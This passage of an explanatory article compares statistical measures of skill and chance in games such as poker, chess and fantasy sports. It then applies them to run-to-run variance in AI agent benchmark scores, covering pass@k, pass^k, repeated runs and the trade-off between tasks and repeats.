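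For players with 100 games per half, λ is 0.5 and *r*₃ is 0.71. If nobody learns anything but better players play slightly more, with a correlation of 0.1 between skill and playing time, then *r*₁ is 0.071 and the formula gives 0.041. With 20,000 players, even this tiny value produces a t-statistic of about 5.8 and full credit for learning. On the same assumptions, a correlation of about 0.04 would produce rummy's entire learning effect. The published data don't show whether better players played more, but the Lumosity results make it plausible.

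Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, found that this kind of false positive becomes more common as samples grow, sometimes approaching 100%. Adding players therefore makes the problem worse, but adding games per player reduces it. They recommend structural equation models, which treat a measurement such as an early win rate as an imperfect sign of a hidden quantity and estimate the measurement's error along with the effect. With game records, researchers could estimate this error by comparing each player's results in odd- and even-numbered games.

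### Fitting a curve to each player

Stafford and Vaci propose fitting a formal learning curve to each player's record. In one common version, performance after *n* games is:

*f*(*n*) = *u* − *an*^(−*c*)

The ceiling *u* is the level the player approaches with unlimited practice. The gain *a* is the distance from the starting level to the ceiling, and *c* sets how quickly the player covers it. With a ceiling of 70%, a gain of 20 points and a rate of 0.5, a player's expected win rate is 50% in the first game, 60% in the fourth, 65% in the sixteenth and 68% in the hundredth. A player who won 68% from the start and never improved would have a similar win rate in later games, but the curves would show that only the first player learned. The curve also fits experts who have stopped improving because they are close to their ceiling, whereas the skill score's regression gives each extra game the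 same effect.

This deals well with the sample-size problem, since a 20-point gain is the same size however many people play. It also helps with dropout. Steyvers and Benjamin fitted a curve to each person and used it to estimate how those who quit would have performed had they continued. The corrected group averages rose less steeply than the originals, especially for older users. Their model also assumed that people in the same age group have broadly similar curves, so it could use data from the rest of the group to help estimate the curve of someone with a short record. This reduces the effect of noisy data.

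If the performance measure is a win rate and the platform matches opponents evenly, the fitted curve will be flat, so researchers still need ratings or an absolute score. If coin-tossers stopped at their first loss, every record would be a run of wins followed by a loss, and every curve would slope downwards although nobody's skill had changed. Steyvers and Benjamin did not allow the gain to be negative, which was sensible for their games, but with that limit some coin-tossers would appear to learn and none would appear to get worse. Researchers could guard against this by comparing each curve with a flat line on games that the fit did not use.

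The choice of curve also matters. Stafford and Vaci call the fitting "an operation of some delicacy". On Lumosity, the formula above predicted later performance better than an exponential curve, which tended to underestimate it. In tournament chess, *Playing off the curve* found that the exponential did better, but that neither curve suited the many players who made their biggest gains only after their first few years. *Piecewise power laws in individual learning curves* (Donner and Hardy, 2015) analysed 25,280 records and found that several joined curves usually fitted better than one. Performance often dipped briefly at a join and then rose above its earlier level, as might happen when someone switches to a better strategy.

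Breaks in practice can also affect scores. In *Comparing models of learning and relearning in large-scale cognitive training data sets*, Kumar, Benjamin and colleagues (2022) followed 39,157 Lumosity users and found that people relearned quickly even after more than two years away. They explained this by separating long-term skill from readiness for the task, which can't be told apart by counting games played.

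Curve fitting also needs long records. Donner and Hardy used records of 500 measurements, each a graded score, which carries more information than a win or a loss. The ludo analysis included players with ten games a month, far too few to estimate a starting level, a rate and a ceiling for each person.

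## Other ways to measure skill in games

Banerjee and colleagues cite three older measures of skill that don't require a record of players improving. One compares a beginner with a perfect player, another measures the spread of players' ratings, and the third checks whether players who won in the first half of a season kept winning in the second.

### A beginner, an expert and a player who knows the cards

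Borm and van der Genugten (1996), in *On a Measure of Skills for Games with Chance Elements*, set out to give regulators in countries such as the Netherlands and Austria an objective measure of the skill in casino games. Dreef (2005), in *Skill and Strategy in Games*, a thesis that the two supervised at Tilburg University, explains how the measure works. It compares the expected winnings of three players:

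- The beginner has just learned the rules and follows a simple strategy.
- The optimal player makes the best possible decisions with the information that the rules allow.
- The "fictive" player also knows in advance how every chance event will turn out, such as which cards will come, but can't change it.

The *learning effect* is the optimal player's winnings minus the beginner's. The *random effect* is the fictive player's winnings minus the optimal player's. The measure is then:

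relative skill = learning effect/(learning effect + random effect)

Suppose a beginner loses €10 in an average evening, an optimal player wins €2 and a player who knows the coming cards wins €20. Optimal play improves on the beginner's result by €12, and knowing the cards adds another €18, so relative skill is 12/(12 + 18) = 0.4. Relative skill is 0 in a game of pure chance and 1 in a game of pure skill. Dreef leaves it to judges to decide how high the score must be for a game to count as a game of skill.

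The original version had trouble with games that involve no cards or dice. In one such game, two players each lay down a coin and reveal it at the same time. The first player wins €1 if the coins match and loses €1 if they don't. The best strategy is to choose heads or tails at random, which is also what a beginner would do, so the learning effect is zero. The original measure counted only outside sources of chance, and this game has none, so the random effect was also zero and the game scored 1, the same as chess.

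*A new relative skill measure for games with chance elements* (Dreef, Borm and van der Genugten, 2004) corrected this by letting the fictive player also know the result of an opponent's random choices. That player wins €1 every time, while the beginner and the optimal player average zero, so relative skill falls from 1 to 0. The revised measure also has the opponents respond as well as they can to each of the three players, whereas in the original all three faced the same fixed strategy.

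Dreef applies the revised measure to a tiny version of poker. Three players each put 2 units into the pot and receive one card, either high or low. A player may then bet 8 units, and the others must match the bet or fold. The beginner bets with a high card and passes or folds with a low one. Optimal play includes some deception, such as passing with a high card or bluffing with a low one.

| Expected winnings | First to act | Second to act | Third to act | Average |
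|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beginner | −0.25 | −0.25 | 0.00 | −0.17 |
| Optimal player | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Fictive player | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The learning effect is 0.14 and the random effect is 0.52, which gives a relative skill of 0.22. The optimal player loses slightly on average because the method treats the other two players as a team.

The score depends heavily on the assumed beginner. If the casino in the earlier example gave beginners a leaflet on strategy and they lost €4 instead of €10, the game's score would drop from 0.4 to 0.25 even though the rules hadn't changed. Dreef acknowledges the problem and suggests three ways to define a beginner: assume that beginners choose randomly among the moves that aren't obviously stupid, observe real novices, or ask a gambling expert.

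Optimal play is a harder obstacle, because nobody can calculate it for most games that people play. Potter van Loon, van den Assem and van Dolder (2015), in *Beyond Chance?*, point out that the measure can't be applied accurately to No Limit Texas Hold'em, the most popular form of poker, because the betting can develop in a practically infinite number of ways. Dreef avoided this problem in a study of an online game about managing a Formula One team by using strong participants in place of the optimal player and estimating the role of chance from the scores. This makes the measure usable, but the result depends on how good those participants were.

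Silver (2025), in *Quantifying Skill and Chance*, also works from a game's rules but replaces the beginner with a player who moves at random. *K* is how much a player gains against a random opponent by playing as well as possible instead of at random. *L* is how much a random player's result would change if every chance event went the best possible way instead of the worst. The index is (*K* − *L*)/(*K* + *L*), which runs from −1 for pure luck to 1 for pure skill. Poker has a *K* of 0.40 and an *L* of 0.20, so it scores 0.33, on the skill side of the scale.

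Random play is easy to define but is a poor model of a beginner. Dreef rejects it for poker because even a novice can find a better strategy. Silver describes the results for games with hidden information, including poker, as rough classifications. Every game without chance events scores 1, so the index can't distinguish chess from tic-tac-toe.

Novomatic Holland, a gambling company, sponsored Borm and van der Genugten's later work on their measure, published in 2001.

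### How far apart the ratings lie

Duersch and colleagues avoid ideal players and work entirely from the results of real ones. They start everyone on an Elo rating of 0 and use the ratings to predict each match. If one player's rating is *D* points higher than the other's, that player's expected score is:

*E* = 1/(1 + 10^(−*D*/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as 0.5 and a loss as 0. A player's expected score is 0.5 against an equally rated opponent, 0.64 with a 100-point rating lead and 0.91 with a 400-point lead. After the match, each player's rating changes by *k* × (actual score − expected score), so an unexpected win raises the winner's rating more than an expected one.

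For each game, the researchers choose the value of *k* that makes the predictions most accurate, which is 57.0 for chess and 4.9 for two-player poker. With these values, a chess player who beats someone rated 100 points lower gains about 20 points, while a poker player gains fewer than 2, because one poker result is much weaker evidence of who is better.

If results were pure chance, the best *k* would be close to zero and all the ratings would stay near their starting point. If some players are consistently better, their ratings rise above the rest. Duersch and colleagues therefore measure skill by the standard deviation of the ratings. As a check, they replaced every result in three of their datasets with a coin flip, and the standard deviation among regular players fell below 0.6 points.

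This puts games in order but doesn't show where skill starts to outweigh chance. For that, the researchers built an artificial game called *50%-chess*. They took 4.25 million real chess results, replaced a random half of them with coin flips (allowing draws as often as in real chess) and calculated the ratings again. A game with a narrower spread than 50%-chess counts as mostly chance. These are some of the results for players with at least 25 matches:

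| Game | Standard deviation of ratings | Expected score of a player one standard deviation better | Matches needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 278.9 | 83.3% | 1 |
| Chess | 171.7 | 72.9% | 3 |
| Tetris, two players | 95.7 | 63.4% | 7 |
| 50%-chess | 44.9 | 56.4% | 27 |
| Rummy, two players | 35.9 | 55.1% | 43 |
| Backgammon | 24.8 | 53.6% | 89 |
| Poker, two players | 22.9 | 53.3% | 105 |

The last column gives how many matches the better player needs to have at least a 75% chance of winning more than half of them. Poker falls well below the benchmark. The researchers had to replace about 75% of the chess results with coin flips to make chess ratings as narrow as poker ratings. For a stricter benchmark, an imaginary game in which the better player always wins unless a coin flip decides the match, they had to replace about 85% of results to match poker.

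Duersch and colleagues give two reasons why professionals can still make a living from poker. Professionals play a huge number of matches, so a small advantage adds up, and they look for weak opponents. The average skill gap between two poker opponents was 1.32 standard deviations, twice the 0.66 in chess.

The answer also depends on what counts as one match. In the poker data, a whole tournament, played until one person has all the chips, is one match. If a match were the best of 105 such tournaments, a player one standard deviation better would win about 75% of the time, slightly more than in a single game of chess. Poker would then look about as skilful as chess, even though its rules had not changed. German courts similarly treat the card game skat as a game of skill when a tournament has at least 36 rounds, but matches in the skat data had only three to twelve.

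The spread of ratings also depends on how many matches players have played, because new players' ratings haven't had time to move far from zero. In two-player poker, the standard deviation is 6.1 points for all players, 22.9 for those with at least 25 matches and 30.8 for those with at least 100. Ratings in the benchmark game, 50%-chess, spread out in the same way, and poker's standard deviation stays below the benchmark's at all three cut-offs. Some of the other games involved less luck than usual. Yahtzee opponents, for example, received the same dice rolls, an idea related to mirrored play.

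The most serious limitation is that the measure depends on which players are in the data. If every chess player in the data were equally good, their ratings would be close together and chess would look like a game of chance. Ratings would also be too close together if strong players met only strong players and weak players only weak ones, because the best player in each group would end up with a similar rating. A few matches between the groups are enough to fix the second problem, but nothing in the method fixes the first. The researchers tried to use data as representative as possible.

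Duersch and colleagues also ran a simpler test that predicted each result from the player's average score in earlier matches. The link was statistically significant in every two-player game they tested, and ranking the games by its strength gave nearly the same order as the ratings did. But a player's past average explained only 1.8% of the variation in single chess results and 0.1% in poker. A low R² is therefore normal when the outcome is a single match, even in a game of skill.

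### Winning in both halves of the season

That simpler test is one of four that the economist Steven Levitt and two co-authors proposed for telling games of skill from games of pure chance:

1. Do players have different expected winnings?
2. Can characteristics known beforehand predict who will do better?
3. Do players' decisions affect their results?
4. Do the same players keep doing well over time?

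If the answer to all four is no, the game is one of chance. Levitt and Miles (2011), in *The Role of Skill Versus Luck in Poker*, provide an example of the second test. They used published rankings and earlier results to identify 720 of the 32,496 entrants in the 2010 World Series of Poker as highly skilled. Those players made an average return of 30.5% on their entry fees, while everyone else lost 15.6%. Much of the gap comes from one large tournament, without which the highly skilled players gained 9.8% and the others lost 13.8%.

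*Luck and the Law* (Getty, Li and colleagues, 2018) applied the other three tests to FanDuel, a fantasy-sports site where participants choose a team of real athletes within a budget and score points based on how those athletes perform. The data covered two seasons of contests in baseball, basketball, American football and ice hockey. FanDuel supplied the data and paid for part of the research, but had no editorial control.

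For the first test, Getty and colleagues divided participants into five groups by number of entries submitted. They found that people tended to quit after a run of losses, which lowered the win rates of those who played few games. To correct for this, they removed each person's last five games. The least active group then won 48% of the time and the most active won 61%.

The correction is imperfect. If an analyst removed only the last toss from the records of the coin-tossers who stop at their first loss, their win rate would be 100%, because that toss is their only loss. Something similar may have happened on FanDuel, where all five groups in football and hockey won more than half their games after the trimming, although only half of all entries can win. The 61% also comes from very few people, since the most active group had only 2 to 15 participants in each sport and season. The gap between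 the groups is still hard to explain by chance, and win rates in the intermediate groups mostly rise with activity.

For the third test, Getty and colleagues compared participants' teams with teams a computer picked at random within the budget. The participants' win rate ranged from 62% in hockey to 95% in basketball.

The fourth test concerns persistence, and for this the researchers developed a new measure. They recorded each participant's win rate in the first half of the season, *p*, and in the second half, *q*, and combined them in two ways:

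*S* = (*p* + *q* − 1)/√2

*T* = (*q* − *p*)/√2

*S* shows how far above or below 50% the participant was over the whole season, and *T* shows how much the two halves differed. The measure compares how much these two quantities vary across all participants, giving more weight to those with longer records:

*R*\* = 1 − (variance of *T*)/(variance of *S*)

In a game of pure luck, a participant's results in the two halves are unrelated, so *S* and *T* vary equally and *R*\* is about 0. In a game of pure skill, each participant does equally well in both halves, so *T* hardly varies and *R*\* is close to 1. Suppose one participant wins 70% of games in the first half and 60% in the second, and another with the same number of games wins 35% and then 45%. *S*² is 0.045 for the first participant and 0.020 for the second, and *T*² is 0.005 for both. With equal weights, *R*\* is 1 − 0.010/0.065, or about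 0.85.

Getty and colleagues rejected the more familiar regression slope of *q* on *p* because it breaks down in games of pure luck. If everyone plays a very large number of games, all the win rates converge on 50% in both halves, and a line through a single point can have any slope. They also rejected the ordinary correlation, because it would be perfect even if everyone's lead over 50% shrank by half in the second part of the season, whereas a stable skill should preserve the lead.

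Unlike the learning-curve skill score, *R*\* doesn't automatically rise with the number of people in the data. Like the regression slope on past wins, it does rise with the number of games per person, because short records are mostly luck. Getty and colleagues therefore used a typical number of games for each sport when they compared fantasy contests with other activities. On FanDuel, *R*\* passed 0.5 after roughly 5 games in basketball, 20 in baseball, 25 in football and 40 in hockey.

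*R*\* also treats learning as luck. A player who improves from a 40% win rate to 60% adds nothing to the variation in *S* but much to the variation in *T*, which lowers the score. The learning-curve score weights improvement most heavily, so the two measures could rank the same games in opposite orders.

### How many hands of poker?

Luck evens out over time, so a game can also be described by how much play it takes before skill matters more than chance. Fiedler and Rock (2009), in *Quantifying Skill in Games*, called this amount the *critical repetition frequency*. Using records from 51,761 online poker players, they estimated it at about 750 hands and concluded that poker was a game of skill, "but only for this sample".

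Potter van Loon and colleagues estimate that skill matters as much as chance after about 1,500 hands. They use a simple model in which skill decides the winner with probability *π* and a coin flip decides otherwise, so the better player finishes ahead with probability *π* + (1 − *π*)/2. Skill and chance are equally important when *π* is 0.5, so the threshold is the number of hands at which the better player finishes ahead 75% of the time.

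One study used a year of No Limit Texas Hold'em data, with 456 million records, each of one player in one hand. It ranked everyone who had played at least 1,000 hands in the first six months and took the best and worst 1%. It then compared the two groups' winnings on random hands from the second six months. Separate periods were needed because players who were dealt good cards would otherwise look both skilful and successful. The better group was behind 47% of the time after 10 hands, 29% after 1,000 and 4% after 10,000. It reached the threshold of being ahead 75% of the time at 1,471 hands, or roughly 19 to 25 hours at one table.

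The threshold depends heavily on which players are compared. When the researchers compared the top and bottom 10% instead of 1%, it rose to 6,512 hands. Ranking the players another way raised the threshold to 2,139 hands for the 1% comparison and 7,293 for the 10% comparison. The University of Hamburg's *Skill in Poker*, a summary of Fiedler and Rock's project, warns that their estimate also depends heavily on the choice of players, and adds that only a court or a law can decide how many hands are too many for a game of skill.

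The poker data also help to distinguish changes in skill from noise in measuring it. Potter van Loon and colleagues compared each player's results over the first 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 hands with those over the next equally long set, so that losing players would not have shorter records. Ordinary regression slopes were only 0.07 to 0.15, which would suggest that most of a player's advantage disappeared. With a method that allows for luck in both sets, the slopes rose to between 0.86 and 1.11, so differences in skill had barely changed and the low slopes came mainly from luck.

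### What each measure needs

The relative skill measure requires an optimal player, or a convincing substitute, but not a population of real players. An analyst must also decide what a beginner would do and calculate how well a player who knew every chance event in advance would do. This is possible for a small card game, but rarely for a task such as fixing a bug in a large program, where nobody knows what perfect play looks like. Silver's index also requires near-perfect play, but only against an opponent who moves at random.

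The Elo-spread measure needs a population whose members play one another, directly or through shared opponents. It doesn't need an optimal player or knowledge of the rules. The variance ratio also needs a population, because it measures differences between people, but those people don't have to play one another. Calculating a critical number of hands requires only a stronger and a weaker group, provided that the analyst identifies them from separate data.

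The basic test of persistence requires only two sets of results from the same players under the same conditions, so it is the easiest of these ideas to apply to AI agents, most of which work through benchmarks on their own. The variance ratio would need one adjustment, because it measures success relative to 50%, which is the average in a contest where half the entries win but has no special meaning on a benchmark. If two equally capable agents both solved 90% of the tasks in each half of a trial, *R*\* would be 1, even though there was no difference in skill to detect. An evaluator would instead have to measure each agent's results relative to the average of all the agents, much as Getty and colleagues did for cyclocross races, where the results were finishing positions.

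## Run-to-run chance and task choice in agent scores

Persistence is easier to test in AI agents than in people because an agent can attempt a task again with no memory of the first attempt. People, as Wang points out, can't completely forget what they thought the first time. Repeated runs on the same tasks also separate luck in how each run went from luck in which tasks were in the test, which a single score mixes together.

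Two agents can each average 50% on the same 100 tasks in different ways. A steady agent always solves the same 50 tasks and fails the other 50. An erratic agent has an even chance of solving each task on every run. One run per task can't distinguish them, because each agent records about 50 passes and 50 failures. On a second run, the steady agent repeats all 100 results, while the erratic agent's results change on about 50 tasks.

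### Splitting the variance

A pass counts as 1 and a failure as 0, and *p* is the agent's average success rate. The *variance* of a result is its average squared distance from *p*, which equals *p*(1 − *p*). Both agents have a variance of 0.25.

Now let *q* be the agent's success rate on one particular task over many runs. Results on that task vary from run to run with a variance of *q*(1 − *q*). Averaged over all tasks, this run-to-run variance equals the mean of *q* minus the mean of *q*². The success rates also differ from task to task, and their variance equals the mean of *q*² minus *p*². When we add the two, the mean of *q*² cancels out. The mean of *q* is simply *p*, which leaves:

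*p*(1 − *p*) = variance of *q* between tasks + average of *q*(1 − *q*) within tasks

The whole variance of 0.25 lies between tasks for the steady agent, whose *q* is always 0 or 1, and within tasks for the erratic agent, whose *q* is 0.5 on every task. Real agents fall between these extremes. An agent that solves half the tasks 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time has a variance of about 0.12 between tasks and 0.13 within them.

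Task-draw variation comes from the between-task part. If an agent were equally likely to solve every task, the evaluator's choice of tasks wouldn't matter.

To estimate the within-task part, an evaluator runs each task *K* times and counts the successes, *c*. The estimate for that task is:

*c*(*K* − *c*)/(*K*(*K* − 1))

The evaluator averages this over all the tasks, then subtracts the average from *p*(1 − *p*) to get the between-task part. A task the agent passed four times out of five contributes (4 × 1)/(5 × 4) = 0.2, one it passed three times contributes 0.3, and one it always passed or always failed contributes 0. With one run per task, the formula divides by zero, so the evaluator can't estimate the split.

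The estimate equals half the chance that two runs of the task disagree. The erratic agent's runs disagree half the time, which gives the correct figure of 0.25. If a benchmark awards partial credit, the evaluator can use the sample variance of each task's scores instead.

### At least once, or every time

Many benchmarks report repeated runs as *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of *k* runs succeeds, or *pass^k*, the chance that all *k* succeed. For the steady agent, both are 50% for any *k*. For the erratic agent, pass@5 is 97% and pass^5 is 3%.

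Evaluators usually make more runs than *k* and average over every possible choice of *k* runs from the *K* they have. Bjarnason and colleagues give these formulas for each task, and average the results over the benchmark:

pass@k = 1 − C(*K* − *c*, *k*)/C(*K*, *k*)

pass^k = C(*c*, *k*)/C(*K*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. Suppose an agent passed a task in 6 of 10 runs. Of the C(10, 2) = 45 possible pairs of runs, 6 contain only failures and 15 contain only successes. So pass@2 is 1 − 6/45 ≈ 87%, and pass^2 is 15/45 ≈ 33%.

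The run-to-run variance equals pass@2 minus pass@1. Both are *q*(1 − *q*), the probability that a first attempt fails and a second succeeds. With exactly three runs per task, the variance is also one third of the gap between pass@3 and pass^3, so readers can often calculate the variance split from published figures.

The right measure depends on how people will use the agent. pass@k suits work where someone can recognise a correct answer, such as code with a reliable test, because extra attempts are less useful when no one can tell the good ones from the bad. pass^k suits work that an agent does repeatedly without supervision. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a set of coding tests, treats pass@3 as a sign of capability and pass^3 as a sign of reliability, and finds that scores drop two- to threefold from pass@3 to pass^3. If capability means an expected success rate, however, the matching measure is pass@1,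 the average over single runs.

### Sixty thousand runs on SWE-bench Verified

Bjarnason and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model, scaffold and temperature ten times each, for a total of 60,000 runs. The standard deviation of each combination's score across its ten repeats ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The gap between its best and worst scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, but the standard deviation is a better guide to run-to-run variation because the gap tends to widen as the number of repeats grows. With ten repeats, the best score is typically about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, so a developer who published only the best of ten could gain 2 points or more by luck.

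In all six pairings of model and scaffold, the standard deviation at temperature 0 was at least as high as at the normal setting, although ten repeats are too few to show a real increase. In one example at temperature 0, two runs on the same task matched for 93 tokens and then differed slightly in wording. In one run, the agent then searched a single file and put new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

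Lowering the temperature can also change the agent's capability. DeepSWE-preview, a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training for coding, solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature with a simple scaffold but only 20.4% at temperature 0. Averaging over several runs reduces noise without changing the expected score.

Two of the combinations show how differently the variance can split:

- DeepSWE-preview with the R2E-Gym scaffold averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points.
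- Devstral-2, a larger coding model from Mistral, averaged 63.5% with the simpler scaffold, nano-agent, and had a standard deviation of 1.1 points.

If tasks vary independently, the variance of a score across repeats is the run-to-run variance divided by the number of tasks. For DeepSWE-preview, the run-to-run variance is 500 × 0.015² = 0.113. The total variance is 0.344 × 0.656 = 0.226, so about half of it comes from differences between runs. The same calculation for Devstral-2 gives 0.061 out of 0.232, or about a quarter.

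These shares are rough because the calculation squares a standard deviation estimated from ten repeats, which could easily be a third too high or almost half too low. That error alone means the share for DeepSWE-preview could be anywhere from about a quarter to the whole.

The pass rates provide a tighter check. DeepSWE-preview has a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%, so in a typical set of five runs, 37.4% of tasks pass at least once and fail at least once. Each of those tasks has a sample variance of 0.2 or 0.3, and the others have none, so the average run-to-run variance must lie between 0.075 and 0.112, which is 33% to 50% of the total. For Devstral-2, with a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%, the range is 23% to 35%. The estimate of about half for DeepSWE-preview is therefore at the top of its possible range, and the estimate of about a quarter for Devstral-2 is near the bottom.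 The difference between the two agents is probably real, but smaller than the standard deviations suggest.

Bjarnason and colleagues also calculate how many repeats an evaluator needs to detect a gap between two agents. If *σ* is the standard deviation across repeats and *Δ* is the gap, the number for each agent is:

2 × ((1.96 + 0.84) × *σ*/*Δ*)²

The 1.96 sets the usual 5% threshold for significance, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap. With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a 2-point gap requires nine repeats of the benchmark, or 4,500 runs, per agent. Detecting a 1-point gap requires 36 repeats, or 18,000 runs.

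This calculation covers only run-to-run variation. Nine repeats are enough to show which agent is better on those 500 tasks, but not necessarily on other tasks of the same kind. Even with unlimited repeats, the choice of tasks would give DeepSWE-preview's score a standard error of about 1.6 points. The gap between two similar agents would have a standard error of more than 2 points, though comparing them task by task can reduce it.

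### Steady agents and erratic ones

GPT-6 Astra comes close to the steady agent on the desktop tasks in *cua-speedrun*. It received full credit on 42 of the 50 tasks in all five runs, on two tasks in four runs, and on six tasks in none. Only the two inconsistent tasks contribute to the run-to-run variance, at 0.2 each, so the average over all 50 tasks is 0.4/50 = 0.008, or about 7% of the total variance. Allowing five attempts instead of one raises the success rate only slightly, from 87.2% (pass@1) to 88.0% (pass@5).

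The hardest tasks in *ORAgentBench* (2026), which tests operations research (the mathematics of planning and scheduling), are at the other extreme. The model DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted every task three times under identical conditions. It solved 11 of the 34 hard tasks at least once but only one all three times. The table shows the split for these results and the earlier ones.

| Agent and tasks | Runs per task | Success rate | Run-to-run variance | Share of total variance |
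|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, desktop tasks | 5 | 87.2% | 0.008 | 7% |
| Devstral-2, SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 63.5% | 0.054 to 0.081 | 23% to 35% |
| DeepSWE-preview, SWE-bench Verified | 10 | 34.4% | 0.075 to 0.112 | 33% to 50% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, easy ORAgentBench tasks | 3 | 39.6% | 0.115 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, medium tasks | 3 | 28.5% | 0.098 | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, hard tasks | 3 | 13.7% | 0.098 | 83% |

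A success rate is still meaningful when the share in the last column is high. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 13.7% is an estimate of its capability on hard tasks, but a list of the hard tasks it solved in one run would be a poor guide to which ones it would solve next time.

Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, propose publishing the between-task share with every accuracy figure. This share, called the *intraclass correlation*, is 1 for the steady agent and 0 for the erratic one. The researchers ran two search agents 64 times on each question in GAIA, a benchmark of research and reasoning. On the hardest level, an agent built on GPT-4o answered 6.6% correctly, with an intraclass correlation of 0.30, and one built on GPT-5 answered 44.2%, with a correlation of 0.63.

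Mustahsan and colleagues argue that a gain in accuracy is trustworthy only if the intraclass correlation also rises. This rule can fail because the correlation depends on how much the tasks differ in difficulty as well as on how consistent the agent is. Suppose a developer replaces the steady agent with one that solves each task 95% of the time. Accuracy rises from 50% to 95%, but the correlation falls from 1 to 0 because all tasks are equally hard for the new agent. The new agent's run-to-run variance, which is only 0.0475, is a better measure of its consistency.

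Run-to-run variation can be concentrated in a few tasks. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 professional tasks that award partial credit. The variance in scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 between runs of the same task, so run-to-run variation made up 22% of the total. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median task had a standard deviation of 0.007 across runs, while tasks that moved between pass, partial credit and fail had a standard deviation of 0.350. The model passed 24 tasks at least once, but only 12 of them in all five runs.

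The amount of variation wasn't stable either. In those runs, 25% of the 87 tasks changed category. Sediqin and colleagues then drew 50 of the 87 at random and ran each five more times with the same settings. They expected about 13 to change category, but 23 did (46%). Chance alone wouldn't usually produce so large a difference, so conditions may have changed between the two sets of runs, perhaps on the servers that host the model.

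*cua-speedrun* may also contain a small example of shared conditions. Both of GPT-6 Astra's inconsistent tasks failed in the same run through the benchmark. If tasks varied independently, its run-to-run variance on individual tasks would imply a standard deviation of 1.3 points in the overall score, but the actual figure was 1.8. Two failures could easily coincide by chance, but evaluators should still calculate both figures, because a problem that affects many tasks at once makes the overall score less stable than in the task-by-task estimate.

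Long tasks give small differences between runs more chances to grow. Claude Sonnet 4.6 attempted one human-resources task in *SaaS-Bench* three times and earned 0.00, 0.21 and 0.68 of the credit, although the software started from an identical state each time. *SaaS-Bench* uses a simple model to explain why complete success is hard to achieve reliably. If a task has 12 independent checks and the agent passes each with probability 0.95, it passes all of them only 54% of the time (0.95¹²), so an agent that rarely fails any single check can still complete the task in one run and fail it in the next.

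The researchers chose the human-resources task as an extreme example of the problem. Across the benchmark, taking the best of three attempts raised the average partial score of four models by about 8 points. Some models were also consistently poor. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro scored 0.10 in all three of its runs on the expense-reimbursement task, where Qwen's scores ranged from 0.10 to 0.80.

### Fifty-two attempts at one task

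A few runs per task are enough to estimate an average over many tasks, but they give little information about any one task. *Identical Runs, Different Results* instead repeats a single task many times. The agent has to improve a working program that predicts which US flights will leave late. The score is the chance that the finished program ranks a late flight above one that left on time, measured on a million flights that the agent never sees.

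The main experiment paired three scaffolds with two models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times. Excluding ten runs that broke the task's data rules, the average scores of the best and worst pairings differed by 0.0095, less than the typical standard deviation between runs of the same pairing (0.0107). When the researchers compared two pairings with the same model on three runs each, the weaker one scored higher 28% to 44% of the time, depending on the pairings.

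The researchers used the same formula as the SWE-bench study to estimate how many runs it would take to tell scaffolds apart. Detecting the largest gap between scaffolds on one model would take about 113 runs per scaffold, and on a larger model tested later it would take 39. Both figures are probably too low for a new comparison, because the researchers picked the largest gaps after seeing the results.

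Running an agent three times can help a team get a better program, even though three runs can't reliably show which agent is better. Making three attempts, discarding any that broke the data rules and keeping the one that did best on a separate set of flights raised the median score by 0.0081. That gain was almost as large as the gap between the best and worst pairings.

All of this variation is run-to-run, because there is only one task. Even 1,000 runs of each pairing would not show which pairing is better at improving other programs. On flights from a later year, the programs kept only a third of their improvement over the original, which suggests how much the choice of data can matter.

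### More runs or more tasks

For an agent tested on *n* tasks with *K* runs each, the standard error of the score is:

√(between-task variance/*n* + run-to-run variance/(*nK*))

Extra runs reduce only the second term. With unlimited runs, an evaluator would know the agent's exact success rate on every task in the test, but those tasks might still be easier or harder than average. The table shows the standard error, in percentage points, for three agents with a capability of 50%. The mixed agent solves half the tasks 85% of the time and the other half 15% of the time.

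| Test | Steady agent | Mixed agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tasks, 1 run each | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 100 tasks, 5 runs each | 5.0 | 3.8 | 2.2 |
| 100 tasks, 25 runs each | 5.0 | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| 500 tasks, 1 run each | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Extra runs are a waste of money for the steady agent. Five runs per task help with the mixed agent, but another twenty add almost nothing. The second and fourth rows use the same total number of runs, and spreading them over 500 tasks is at least as good for every agent as repeating fewer tasks.

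Mustahsan and colleagues point out that, in general, adding tasks while keeping the total number of runs fixed shrinks the first term and leaves the second unchanged. In their example, the between-task variance is five times the run-to-run variance. With 400 runs, testing 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than testing 10 tasks 40 times each.

Another formula in the same paper, which gives the standard error as √(*p*(1 − *p*)/(*nK*)), is misleading because it assumes every run is an independent observation. For the steady agent with 100 tasks and 25 runs each, it gives 1 point instead of 5, because it counts 25 copies of each result as new evidence. The formula is right for the erratic agent, but the only way to tell which kind of agent you have is to check how often its results repeat.

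Running tasks more than once is still useful. A benchmark has a limited number of tasks, and new ones take time to write and check. Once an evaluator has used them all, only extra runs can improve the estimate. If the goal is to measure performance on the benchmark's own tasks alone, the first term disappears and extra runs can remove all the remaining error. Evaluators also need some repeats to measure the split. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to divide a fixed budget between tasks and repeats. The method sets the margin of error from disagreements between runs of the same task, so the margin is narrower when the repeats mostly agree.

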